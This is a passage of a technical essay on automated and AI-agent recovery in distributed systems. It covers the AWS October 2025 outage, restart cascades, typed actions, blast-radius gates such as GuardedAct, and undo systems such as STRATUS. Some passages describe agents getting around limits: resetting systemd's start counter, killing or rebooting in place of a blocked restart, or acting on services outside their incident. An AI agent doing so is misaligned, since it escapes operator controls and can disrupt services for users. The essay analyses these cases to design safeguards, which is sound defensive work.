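Several of these mechanisms combined in the outage that hit AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner writes plans for DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. One Enactor was running unusually late. A second applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The late Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with an old one, which the second Enactor deleted because of its age. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and no Enactor could repair it.

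The delayed Enactor had checked that its plan was the newest only once, before it started. That check was out of date by the time the Enactor wrote the plan, just as an approval can be out of date by the time an action runs.

Engineers restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but the failure had already spread to EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. EC2's manager holds a lease on each physical server, which it renews using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and the manager now tried to renew so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, since the manager was still stuck after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the manager, and by 5:28 it had renewed every lease.

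The delay had left a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines started without working connections. Health checks on AWS's load balancers failed on these machines, passed when the settings arrived, then failed on others. Each failed check removed capacity from service until a later check passed. These constant changes overloaded the health-check system and made its checks run late, which triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned this failover off at 9:36 a.m.

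Automated repairs also prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 could not start the replacements. The affected clusters remained unavailable partway through repair, some until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

AWS wrote this account of its own failure, but the account is detailed, and AWS admits several design faults in it. EC2 and the load balancers both began to recover when people slowed the automation down or switched part of it off.

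### How many actions follow from one

A simple model shows how quickly such chains can grow. Suppose each recovery action triggers m others on average. The first action leads to m actions in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The total is 2 when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9 and 20 when m = 0.95, so a small change in m matters most when m is close to 1. When m is 1 or more, the total is infinite.

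The formula assumes that m stays the same however many actions came before. In real systems, earlier actions often raise it. For example, suppose ten servers share a load evenly and each runs at 80% of capacity. If a controller removes one, the others run at 89%. After a second removal they run at 100%, and after a third they would need to run at 114%. The first removal may trigger no further actions, but the third overloads all the remaining servers and can bring them down.

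Suppose the first recovery action triggers 0.5 others on average, and each later one triggers 0.9 because the system is weaker. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 actions, three times what the formula gives for m = 0.5.

The average number of further actions that each action triggers, m, can also hide rare but large cascades. If 95% of actions trigger nothing and 5% trigger ten others at once, m is still 0.5, but most tests would show no cascade. An owner who estimates m from a quiet month's logs will probably underestimate it for a bad day.

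### The loop between db1 and db2

The three policies can create a loop on db1 and db2 if both servers use the same broken archive script and stopping a database takes more than 60 seconds, as it did in the ClusterLabs thread.

1. The disk on db1 is above 95%. Policy C blocks the deletion of the old logs, but Policy B still restarts the database.
2. After 30 seconds of silence, Policy A makes db2 the live server and shuts db1 out.
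3. An engineer or a script brings db1 back as the copy, with the unarchived logs still on its disk.
4. The archive job on db2 fails too. Over the following days, db2's own logs accumulate until its disk passes 95%.
5. Policy B restarts db2, and Policy A moves the live database back to db1.
6. The disk on db1 is still above 95%, so Policy B restarts db1 immediately, and the database moves to db2 again.

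The first return takes days, but once both disks are above the limit, each further switch may take only minutes. Each switch triggers one restart, which triggers one more switch, so m = 1 and the loop does not end on its own. If the old server has not rejoined when the next switch is due, Policy A has no server to move the database to.

The loop is worse than a full disk because each forced switch can lose transactions that the other server has not yet received, and the switches keep happening while the archive script stays broken. Engineers could find the loop before putting the rules into use by checking a formal model of them.

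### Brakes and what they cost

By default, systemd allows a service to start five times in ten seconds. If automatic restarts are on, it waits only 100 milliseconds before each one. Once the service reaches the limit, it stays down until someone intervenes, even if the fault has cleared. Manual starts also count toward the limit, according to systemd-devel's *Excess of StartLimitBurst*. The command `systemctl reset-failed` resets the counter, so an agent with root rights could keep restarting a failing service past the limit.

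The default limit would not stop the loop on db1 and db2. A service exceeds it only by starting more often than once every two seconds, and these restarts are at least a minute apart. Each server also counts only its own starts.

Growing delays between attempts give a system more time to recover. In an example from the systemd manual, the pauses between restarts are 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 seconds. This feature is off by default. A long pause prolongs the outage if the fault clears early in the pause. If many clients use the same delays, they will retry together, so AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends adding a random amount to each pause and limiting the number of retries.

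A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a failing service for a while, then allows a few trial calls. This protects the service but turns away some requests that would have succeeded. According to Nextpoint's summary, circuit breakers are also hard to test because they make a system behave differently during a failure. Amazon prefers to give each client a stock of tokens. Each retry uses one, and when none are left, the client can retry only at a low fixed rate.

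Failover is usually limited by a cool-down, a period after a switch during which the software may not switch again. A one-day cool-down on Policy A would break the loop whenever the second switch came within a day of the first. But if the new live server really failed during that day, the database would stay offline until an engineer moved it. Policy B needs its own limit, because otherwise it would keep restarting the same server. After its 2012 outage, GitHub went further and allowed only people to start a failover of its main database.

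Another approach is to delay only the harmful half of a repair. For the gaming platform, Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that wakes a replacement first and puts the slow server to sleep later:

delay before sleep > time to wake a server + message timeout

If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager waits more than 70 seconds. If the slow server sends a message in the meantime, it can stay active. Under the paper's assumptions, this prevents the oscillation even if the designers do not know why servers miss their deadlines. The team tested the design on a model of the platform. The design's drawback is that a server that has really failed stays in the active group longer.

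The cluster software Corosync has a similar safeguard against servers that keep rebooting each other. Its `wait_for_all` setting prevents a rebooted server from taking over until it has contacted its partner. LINBIT notes that Corosync turns this setting on automatically in its two-server mode. But if both servers lose power and only one comes back, that one will not start the services by itself.

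A cap on simultaneous repairs limits the damage from a faulty health check. After the October 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when failed checks trigger a failover. If many machines really have failed, the cap keeps some of them in service, and users will get errors from those. These errors are usually less harmful than removing every machine because of a false alarm.

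### What agents add

None of the incidents above needed a language model, so agents did not create the problem. They change it in at least three ways.

Bilal and colleagues note that an agent can follow an experienced operator's procedure more quickly and across more interfaces. This speed can help, since one second separated recovery from collapse in the MongoDB experiment. But a person who takes ten minutes between repairs unintentionally gives the system time to settle, so an agent needs an explicit waiting time between repairs.

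Agents can also choose actions nobody planned for. GitHub's failover software could do only a few things, and an engineer could set a limit on each. If a limit stops an agent from restarting db1, the agent might stop the process directly, reboot the machine or start a failover, none of which would count as a restart. The limit should therefore cover the effect, such as any interruption of the live database, whatever command causes it. An escalation ladder restricts the order of one agent's attempts but does not count other controllers' actions. Bilal and colleagues include execution budgets and independent checks among the controls an agent should have.

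Running several agents can also increase the number of recovery actions. Suppose each action triggers an average of m further actions, where m is less than 1. If five agents read the same alarm and each starts one repair, the expected total is 5 / (1 − m). When m = 0.5, that is 10 actions, compared with 2 for a single agent. Agents based on the same model may well choose the same repair at the same moment, when their actions are most likely to interfere. A lock that gives each incident to a single agent prevents this, but if that agent stops working, no other agent can take over the incident until the lock expires.

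An agent could also stop a cascade that simpler software would continue. GitHub wrote that any member of its operations team, if asked, would have refused the failovers its software carried out. An agent that reads the recent history might notice that two restarts have freed no disk space and call an engineer. It is not yet clear whether agents do this reliably during an outage, so the limits should not depend on it.

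## Restricting recovery actions and estimating their reach

An agent with a shell can get around a limit on any single command. Engineers can instead give the agent a short list of recovery actions and estimate how much of the system each action could affect before it runs. Restarts deserve the most attention because agents rely on them heavily. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running systems, restarts were 29–40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made.

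### Seven typed actions

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes seven typed actions for repairing microservice systems. It builds on microreboot, a 2004 technique that restarts only the smallest failing part of an application. With the original technique, engineers decided in advance which parts had to restart together. In a microservice system, the dependencies between parts change while the system runs, for example when a team switches on a new feature.

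| Action | What it does | Effect type | How the software recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Runs it again |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensatable | Restores the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Sends traffic back | Reversible | Drains the service again |
| Circuit break | Cuts off calls to an unstable service | Reversible | Resets to the default |
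| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests | Reversible | Removes the cap |
| Scale | Adds or removes copies of a service | Reversible | Makes the opposite change |
| Roll back configuration | Returns to earlier settings | Compensatable | Restores the replaced settings |

The effect type determines what the software does if an action, or the plan around it, fails:

- **Restartable:** the software can simply run the action again.
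- **Reversible:** the action has a fixed inverse, which the software applies automatically.
- **Compensatable:** the plan itself must include the step that makes up for the action.
- **Irreversible:** nothing undoes the action, so the software blocks it unless an operator authorises it separately. None of the seven actions has this type.

These types do not indicate how safe an action is. A restart is easy to repeat, but it cuts off every request in progress, and a reversible action can do harm before the software reverses it.

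In Bindschaedler's design, three language-model agents diagnose the fault, plan the repair and review the plan. Only a small trusted program, the microkernel, can change the system. It rejects any plan that uses an action outside the list or targets a service outside the permitted scope. It gives a specific reason for each rejection, and the planner gets up to three attempts.

On db1, the list would block the deletion in Policy B, because none of the seven actions deletes files. But it would also block the right repair, which is to install a new archive script, and the failover that Policy A requires, because neither is among the seven.

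An owner can add an action by declaring its effect type, how to undo it and which resources it needs to lock. Bindschaedler mentions database failover as a possible addition. For db1, the owner should list planned and forced failover as separate actions and declare the forced one irreversible. A planned failover is reversible if db2 has received every change, but switching back after a forced one does not restore the lost transactions.

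Typed actions can also have numerical limits. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) allows only four actions: adding one copy of a service, adding a tenth of a processor, moving one running copy to another machine, and returning to the previous software version. It also limits how many repairs can run at once. In a replay of 78 plans from three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, the checks passed 77 and refused one that would have added three copies. This shows that current models can keep to such a format, but not that the 77 plans would have helped.

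### Recovery groups and locks

The microkernel needs to know which services a repair may touch. Bindschaedler's software works this out from request traces, which record the services that handled each request:

1. It builds a map of which services have recently called which others.
2. Starting from the failing service, it follows the calls to everything that service depends on.
3. It treats services that call one another in a circle as a single unit, which must restart together.
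4. It orders the units so that each service restarts before the services that call it.
5. It requires draining before the restart of any service with more than 20 callers.

The result is a recovery group of at most 30 services. The software cuts larger groups down to 30 and marks them for a person to review. In a test on traces from Alibaba, 99% of these calculations finished within 21 milliseconds.

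A recovery group contains the services that a repair may restart, while the blast radius also includes services that the restart disturbs, especially those that call the restarted one. In the Alibaba traces, 79.4% of the simulated faults had a recovery group of one service, but a restart affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. One restart in a hundred affected 59 or more.

Locks prevent two repairs from changing the same resource at once. Each plan declares the resources it will touch, which may be one service, a named group of services or the whole cluster. Plans that share a resource run one after the other, and the rest can run in parallel. In a small test, five independent actions took 102 milliseconds in parallel and 510 in sequence. The microkernel always takes locks in the same order, so two plans cannot each hold a lock that the other needs.

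Locks on single services would not stop simultaneous restarts of db1 and db2, so the owner would have to give the pair a shared lock. That lock would apply only to repairs that go through the microkernel, not to those that Patroni or systemd started on its own. Locks also allow harmful actions in sequence, so the loop of switches between db1 and db2 would continue, one switch at a time.

### Harm with raw tools and typed actions

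Bindschaedler compared agents that had ordinary command-line tools with agents limited to the seven actions. A repair counted as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. The online tests used two small demonstration applications with deliberately introduced faults. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| What the agent could use | Simulation | Social network, online | Hotel booking, online |
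|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tools | 77% of 100 | 90% of 30 (74–98%) | Not tested |
| Typed actions | 24% of 100 | 0% of 30 (0–12%) | Not tested |
| Typed actions and a reviewing agent | 4% of 100 | 0% of 50 (0–7%) | 0% of 10 (0–31%) |

The difference between raw tools and typed actions is far too large to be chance, but its size today is uncertain because all the agents used GPT-4, which is years behind current models. A stronger model with raw tools would probably do less damage. Bindschaedler attributes the higher harm rates in simulation to the simulation's pessimistic assumptions. This fits the results for typed actions, but raw tools did more harm online than in simulation.

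The definition of harm is also too lenient for a database. It ignores the first five seconds after an action and any disturbance that ends within the next 30 seconds. A restart that took db1 offline for 20 seconds would count as harmless.

Safety came with slower recovery for some services. Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines, can restart failed services automatically. Where this took about ten seconds, the agents took about 23 because the models took 13 seconds to produce a plan. For services that receive outside traffic, automatic recovery took 75.1 seconds and the agents were about 2% faster. An owner could therefore leave simple restarts to Kubernetes and call the agent only if those restarts fail.

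Giving an agent a fixed set of tools does not guarantee that it helps. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents ran three online applications while about 60 faults occurred in an hour. The agents made changes through specific tools, such as restart, scale and roll back, and separate software checked the targets. The study compared the number of failed or slow requests with the number in a run where nobody intervened.

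With the model Kimi K2.5, four of nine methods left users clearly worse off than doing nothing, with 124–151% as many failed or slow requests. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine did better than doing nothing, with 77–99% as many such requests. One method that apparently made no changes scored 93% and 99% with the two models, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. One method directed 34.9% of its actions at services outside the incident it was handling, the highest share of any method. An accurate recovery group could have blocked many of those actions.

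### GuardedAct: simulating each action

Even an action from a short list can do harm at the wrong moment. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which simulates each proposed action before it is run. A language model ranks several candidates from five types: restart, drain, shift traffic, limit requests and roll back a configuration. The simulation replaces each service with a simple stand-in that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It then applies the action and tracks the effects through the system for 60 simulated seconds.

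The blast radius B of an action a is:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three steps of the target. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the share of simulated time the service is degraded. A service is degraded when its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. A service with a weight of 1 that is degraded for half the simulated time adds 0.5 to B.

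GuardedAct then calculates a "rollback confidence":

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax)(1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the same incident, and r describes how easily people can undo that type of action. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for a request limit, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. Actions with an RC of at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

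The team tested GuardedAct on five kinds of fault in a demonstration social network, running 100 trials for each. The language model was about as capable as GPT-4.

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services damaged | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Typed actions, no simulation | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
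| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Typed actions alone produced more than half of the reduction in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%. The simulation and the gate account for the rest, which includes the effect of sending 35% of actions to people. Recovery with GuardedAct took 61.4 seconds on average, so the trials probably did not include realistic waits for an engineer.

### Why the worst candidate should not set the scale

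Dividing by Bmax makes an action's score depend on what else the model happens to suggest. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 4, equal to four of the busiest services failing for the whole simulation. If it is the only candidate, B / Bmax is 1, so RC is 0.10 and a person must review it. If the model also suggests an action with a blast radius of 10, the score of the restart becomes:

RC = 1 − (4 / 10)(1 − 0.10) = 0.64

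The restart now runs automatically, although it would do exactly as much damage as before. In general, an action runs without review when:

B / Bmax ≤ (1 − 0.6) / (1 − r)

For a restart, the right-hand side is 0.44, so a restart passes whenever another candidate has a blast radius at least 2.25 times as large. The gate can therefore allow a dangerous restart because the model also suggested an absurd action with a much larger blast radius. For a configuration rollback, the right-hand side is 4. Since B / Bmax is never more than 1, the gate never stops a rollback, however many services it would disrupt.

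A fixed scale would solve the first problem. GuardedAct already has one, which labels each blast radius low, medium or high by comparison with 50 past incidents, but the formula for RC doesn't use these labels. A separate upper limit on B would solve the second problem.

Two of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main table reports 5.2% damage at the threshold of 0.6, but its threshold curve shows harm below 4% at all thresholds from 0.55 to 0.70. The recovery and review rates in the table do fit the curve. Cai and colleagues do not define "harm" for the curve, so it may measure something other than damage to healthy services. If it does measure that damage, one of the two figures is wrong.

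### Separate limits and the choice not to act

GuardedAct can hold an action for review, but its list of candidates does not include leaving the system alone, which is sometimes the best choice. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a data-centre link that loses about one packet in 100,000. The cloud provider's guide calls for disabling such a link if at least half of the switch's other links are healthy. In a simulation, disabling the link pushed traffic onto the remaining links and left the slowest 1% of connections with at most 3.6 megabits per second, compared with 14.2 when the faulty link stayed in use.

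*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses at each point whether to carry out a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. The software learns from past incidents to maximise successful repairs while keeping wrong repairs, which fail or make the incident worse, below a set rate. This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which a series of decisions has to earn a high reward while keeping some harm within a limit.

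The software gives each repair three risk scores between 0 and 1:

- **Reach** is the predicted share of services that the repair will disturb.
- **Irreversibility** is 1 minus the probability that a rollback would succeed.
- **Uncertainty** measures how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

The formula for reach is:

reach = (1 / n) Σᵥ σ( Σₖ αₖ (Aᵏ)ᵥₜ )

Here n is the number of services and t is the target. The matrix A records which services are connected, and (Aᵏ)ᵥₜ measures the connection from service v to the target in k steps. The weights αₖ, learned from past incidents, determine how much distant connections count. The function σ turns each service's total into a value between 0 and 1, and the formula averages these values. Unlike GuardedAct, the average gives a rarely used reporting tool the same weight as a busy shop.

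A repair that exceeds any one limit is rejected, however well it scores on the others. A single combined score can hide differences on the individual measures. In an example from the paper, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a reach of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a reach of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

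The paper also describes a network fault that cut off a payment service. The standard procedure was to restart the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart had an irreversibility of 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for this situation, so the software rejected it. Draining connections stayed within all three limits and ended the incident in 52 seconds.

### What the constrained model achieved

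Dai and colleagues tested the model on a ticket-booking application with 41 services, using 1,664 deliberate faults and a simulated operator. Wrong repairs fell from 18.3% with a fixed procedure to 11.2% with the model, and the share of incidents resolved rose from 76.1% to 78.6%. The model passed 36.5% of decisions to a person, while the fixed procedure passed none.

These escalations may explain most of the reduction. The model's formula averages wrong repairs over all decisions, including those it escalates. If the reported rate does the same, at most 63.5% of decisions led to an automatic repair, and at least 17.6% of those repairs were wrong, almost the same as the fixed procedure's 18.3%. Comparing methods at equal escalation rates is more informative. When each method escalated about 34% of decisions, the model made wrong repairs in 11.4% of cases, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for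 four other learning methods.

The model's rate of wrong repairs sometimes exceeded the set limit. It was 11.2% with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not a guarantee, because it depends on future incidents resembling past ones. An owner who needs a rate below 10% should therefore set a limit below 10% and measure the actual rate.

An escalation gate determines whether a repair that passes the three limits should still go to a person. It weighs the severity of the incident and the confidence of the diagnosis against the workload of the on-call engineers. At a workload of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it escalated 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for a gate that did not account for workload. At 0.8, the figures were 2.8% and 7.2%.

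This protects engineers from a flood of requests, but it is risky because engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when an automatic repair is most likely to interfere with another one. The three risk limits still apply, but only to each repair separately. An owner could tighten them as the load rises, so that the software waits more often when nobody is free to answer.

### Deployment data from a cloud network

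*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment at Microsoft Azure. Before each action, the software checks which customers depend on the device, whether enough spare equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress would add to the effect. It blocks any action whose estimated reach exceeds a set limit and passes it to an engineer.

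Malik, who works for Azure, reports that the system resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help. He also reports that it acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers, and that no action spread further than predicted. Malik doesn't give the number of incidents or the length of observation, so readers can't tell how rare serious errors are. For example, even after 300 repairs without a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

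### Scoring a restart and a failover of db1

Suppose three applications use db1: a shop with a traffic weight of 1.0, a billing system with 0.5 and a reporting tool with 0.1. The agent proposes either restarting db1 or forcing a failover to db2. In the simulation, the restart disrupts all three applications for 18 of the 60 seconds. The failover disrupts them for 36 seconds, because db2 has little data in memory. These figures are illustrative.

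For GuardedAct, the restart has a blast radius of 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 and the failover 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. GuardedAct has no failover action, so the calculation below uses its reversibility value for shifting traffic, 0.30:

RC of the restart = 1 − (0.48 / 0.96)(0.90) = 0.55

RC of the failover = 1 − (0.96 / 0.96)(0.70) = 0.30

For the separate limits, Dai and colleagues' example of a database restart has an irreversibility of 0.75. They give no value for a failover, so the table's 0.90 for a forced failover is an assumption. The table's limit of 0.55 comes from the payment case.

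| Action on db1 | GuardedAct | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.55, below 0.6, so a person reviews it | 0.75, above 0.55, so rejected |
| Forced failover | 0.30, so a person reviews it | 0.90, so rejected |

Neither method would let either action run automatically, but GuardedAct comes close to allowing the restart. Without the failover as a second candidate, the restart would score only 0.10.

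Dai and colleagues' model scores irreversibility from the state of the system, so it can give a planned switch a low score if db2 has every change and the switch is easy to reverse. GuardedAct instead uses one fixed value for each type of action, so a planned switch and a forced one would have the same r. Its measure of blast radius counts only slow responses and errors, so it also leaves out lost transactions.

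Both actions are pointless because they leave the archive job broken, and neither score reflects this. Dai and colleagues' model does estimate each repair's chance of success, but it must be trained on similar incidents, and the owner of two database servers may have very few. Waiting is safe only until the disk fills, which is about five hours away in the earlier example.

### When the dependency map is incomplete

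All these methods need a map of which services depend on which. A missing connection makes an action look safer than it is, because the blast radius leaves out the services that connection would have added. Suppose GuardedAct compares restarting db1 with restarting the shop's web server, and the web server restart has a blast radius of 0.45. With a complete map, the db1 restart has a blast radius of 0.48, so it is the worst candidate, with an RC of 0.10. If the map lacks the connection between the shop and db1, the blast radius of the db1 restart falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Its RC rises to 0.64, and the restart runs automatically.

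The direction of the connections also matters. Cai and colleagues count services that are "reachable" from the target but do not specify whether these are the services the target calls or the services that call it. A database usually calls nothing, so counting the services it calls would wrongly give db1 a blast radius close to zero.

Real maps have many gaps. In *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) examined the 2021 dataset from which Bindschaedler took the median of eight affected services. They found that 35% of the traces lacked at least one call and only 58% could be fully reconstructed without special corrections. The true reach of a restart at Alibaba is therefore probably larger.

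A longer record also reveals more connections. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found one service with 13,030 callers in a later Alibaba dataset covering 14 days. The most connected service in Bindschaedler's sample had 74. The paper also found that the connections changed from day to day.

Gaps in traces can go unnoticed because the system keeps working. A request may pass through a queue that does not forward its tracking information, so the next call appears to belong to no request. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services (59%) at a large video platform. Companies also often record only a sample of requests to save money. With half of the traces, Bindschaedler could see only 46% of the connections.

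Bindschaedler's safeguards help only partly. The cap limits a repair to restarting 30 services, but those restarts can still disturb any number of callers missing from the dependency map. The rule to drain services with more than 20 callers relies on the same incomplete map, so a service with 50 callers may be listed with only 15 and restart without draining.

Software can also observe network traffic from within the Linux kernel, without changes to the applications. In *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, Krasnovsky (2026) used this method to predict how failures would affect two applications that recorded no traces of their own. The predictions matched later tests exactly in 17 of 21 cases and were off by at most 4.2 percentage points in the others. In one application, however, the method could not identify the connection between the product catalogue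 and its PostgreSQL database, so it produced no prediction for a database failure. Giving no prediction was the safe response, and a gate should likewise ask a person when an action's reach is unknown.

For db1, the owner can compare the map with PostgreSQL's list of connected clients. A billing job that connects only at night would not appear in a list made at noon, so the owner should collect the list over several weeks and add any rare jobs by hand.

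Even a complete map of calls leaves out recovery rules such as Policy A, which starts a failover if a restart of db1 takes too long. GuardedAct's simulation contains stand-ins for services but not for the programs that monitor and repair them, so it would predict a short interruption where the real system would switch databases. To predict the switch, it would also need Policies A and B, their waiting times, and the current state of both servers.

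## Undoing what an agent has done

Estimates of reach can be wrong, so some permitted actions will still do harm, and someone then needs a way back. Besides the inverse commands and compensating steps that typed actions can use, two methods work on stored data:

- **Snapshot:** the storage system records the contents of its files at one moment and can restore them later.
- **Staged write:** software keeps a change apart from the real files until someone commits it, and can discard it until then.

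On db1, a snapshot on the same disk keeps the contents of every file the agent later deletes, and a staged deletion leaves the original file in place. The disk therefore stays full until someone removes the snapshot or commits the deletion, and after that nobody can restore the files.

### Sagas and compensation

Compensation comes from database research. A database carries out a transaction, a group of changes, either completely or not at all. It usually locks the data involved, so a transaction that lasts for hours delays everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each step Tᵢ a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

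T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, if transaction Tᵢ reserves a seat on a flight, its compensating transaction Cᵢ subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It must not restore the number from before Tᵢ, because other customers may have booked seats since. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes the general aim of compensation as removing one transaction's effects while keeping the changes made by later transactions that read its data. The drawback is that other people can see a half-finished saga and act on it.

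On db1, a saga for repairing the archive could have four steps. T₁ copies the unarchived logs to another disk, T₂ installs the corrected script, T₃ checks that the backup store holds every log, and T₄ deletes the spare copies. If T₃ finds logs missing, C₂ puts the old script back. C₁ then deletes the spare copies, but it must keep any log that exists nowhere else, because PostgreSQL may already have removed the originals if the new script falsely reported success.

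The compensating code also has to survive a crash, as Garcia-Molina and Salem point out, so db1's full disk is a poor place to store it.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Restoring a snapshot of a live service removes everything its users have done since. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail server that preserves this work in three steps:

1. **Rewind:** the system restores all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the damage.
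2. **Repair:** the administrator changes whatever needs changing.
3. **Replay:** the system carries out the users' recorded requests again on the repaired server.

A proxy between the users and the server records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting changes on disk, because replaying those changes would overwrite the repair with the original damage.

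Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For instance, a repaired spam filter might remove a message that its recipient has read. The system compares the new output with a record of the old one and puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. It also delays some effects to leave time for an undo. If the server rejects a message, the sender gets a provisional notice immediately and the final rejection typically four hours later. An administrator who corrects a faulty setting within that time can still deliver the message.

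Rewinding took 590 seconds with 10,000 simulated users, mostly to copy files out of the old snapshot. The storage system's built-in restore took about 8 seconds but erased all later snapshots, so the rewind could not have been reversed. Replaying half an hour of peak traffic took roughly another 23 minutes, during which users could read their mail but not change anything. Today's faster hardware would shorten these times, but a busy service would also have far more to replay.

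### How STRATUS undoes and retries

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to agents that repair cloud services. It uses four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, both with read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. A state machine, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, determines which agent runs next.

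STRATUS measures the severity μ of a state s as a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The severity, μ, is infinite if the whole system is down. Each repair attempt is a transaction of up to 20 commands. The mitigation agent records the starting state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the result if the severity is no higher than at the start, and otherwise calls the undo agent.

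This leads to a property called transactional no-regression, which means that outside a transaction, severity never rises above what it was when the agents detected the failure. The proof covers three cases: reading changes nothing, a transaction that the agent keeps cannot have raised severity, and undoing a transaction restores the state before it. Its two main assumptions are that only one agent at a time can change the system and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. The proof also assumes the 20-command limit, which keeps each attempt short.

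STRATUS pushes a record of the affected resource onto a stack before each change, and its undo agent works back through the stack mechanically. STRATUS either refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

After attempting a fix, STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether all components are healthy. If any check fails, it can undo the attempt and try a different plan, up to nine times.

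### Results and ablations

The team tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab with 13 repair problems and ITBench with 18. The table shows the share of problems solved using GPT-4o, including results for versions of STRATUS with parts removed.

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
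| Benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse state, from which a new plan rarely succeeded. On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. In eight of its 18 problems, restarting the failing programs removed the fault because the test software did not reintroduce it. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as db1's broken archive script.

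The AIOpsLab result is also sensitive to the model's temperature, which controls random variation. It comes from a run at temperature zero, and at four higher settings STRATUS solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the same problems. GPT-4o is much less capable than current models, which would probably find the right repair on the first attempt more often and so need to undo changes less often.

Retrying takes time. STRATUS needed 812 seconds per problem on AIOpsLab, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent.

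### What no-regression leaves out

The guarantee does not cover harm during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers experience the outage in between, although the other agents see only the severity of 15 before and after the transaction.

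Severity also reflects only what its formula counts. If an agent deleted the unarchived logs on db1, the disk alert would clear, severity would fall and the severity rule would keep the change. STRATUS's ban on irreversible commands might prevent this deletion.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system. On db1, the disk keeps filling while the diagnosis agent reads logs, so severity can rise even when no agent acts. A good repair may then look harmful because the original fault got worse in the meantime. Exact undo is also a problem, because restoring the database to its earlier state would erase every order customers had placed since. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change involves application data or outside systems.

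### YoloFS: staging changes to files

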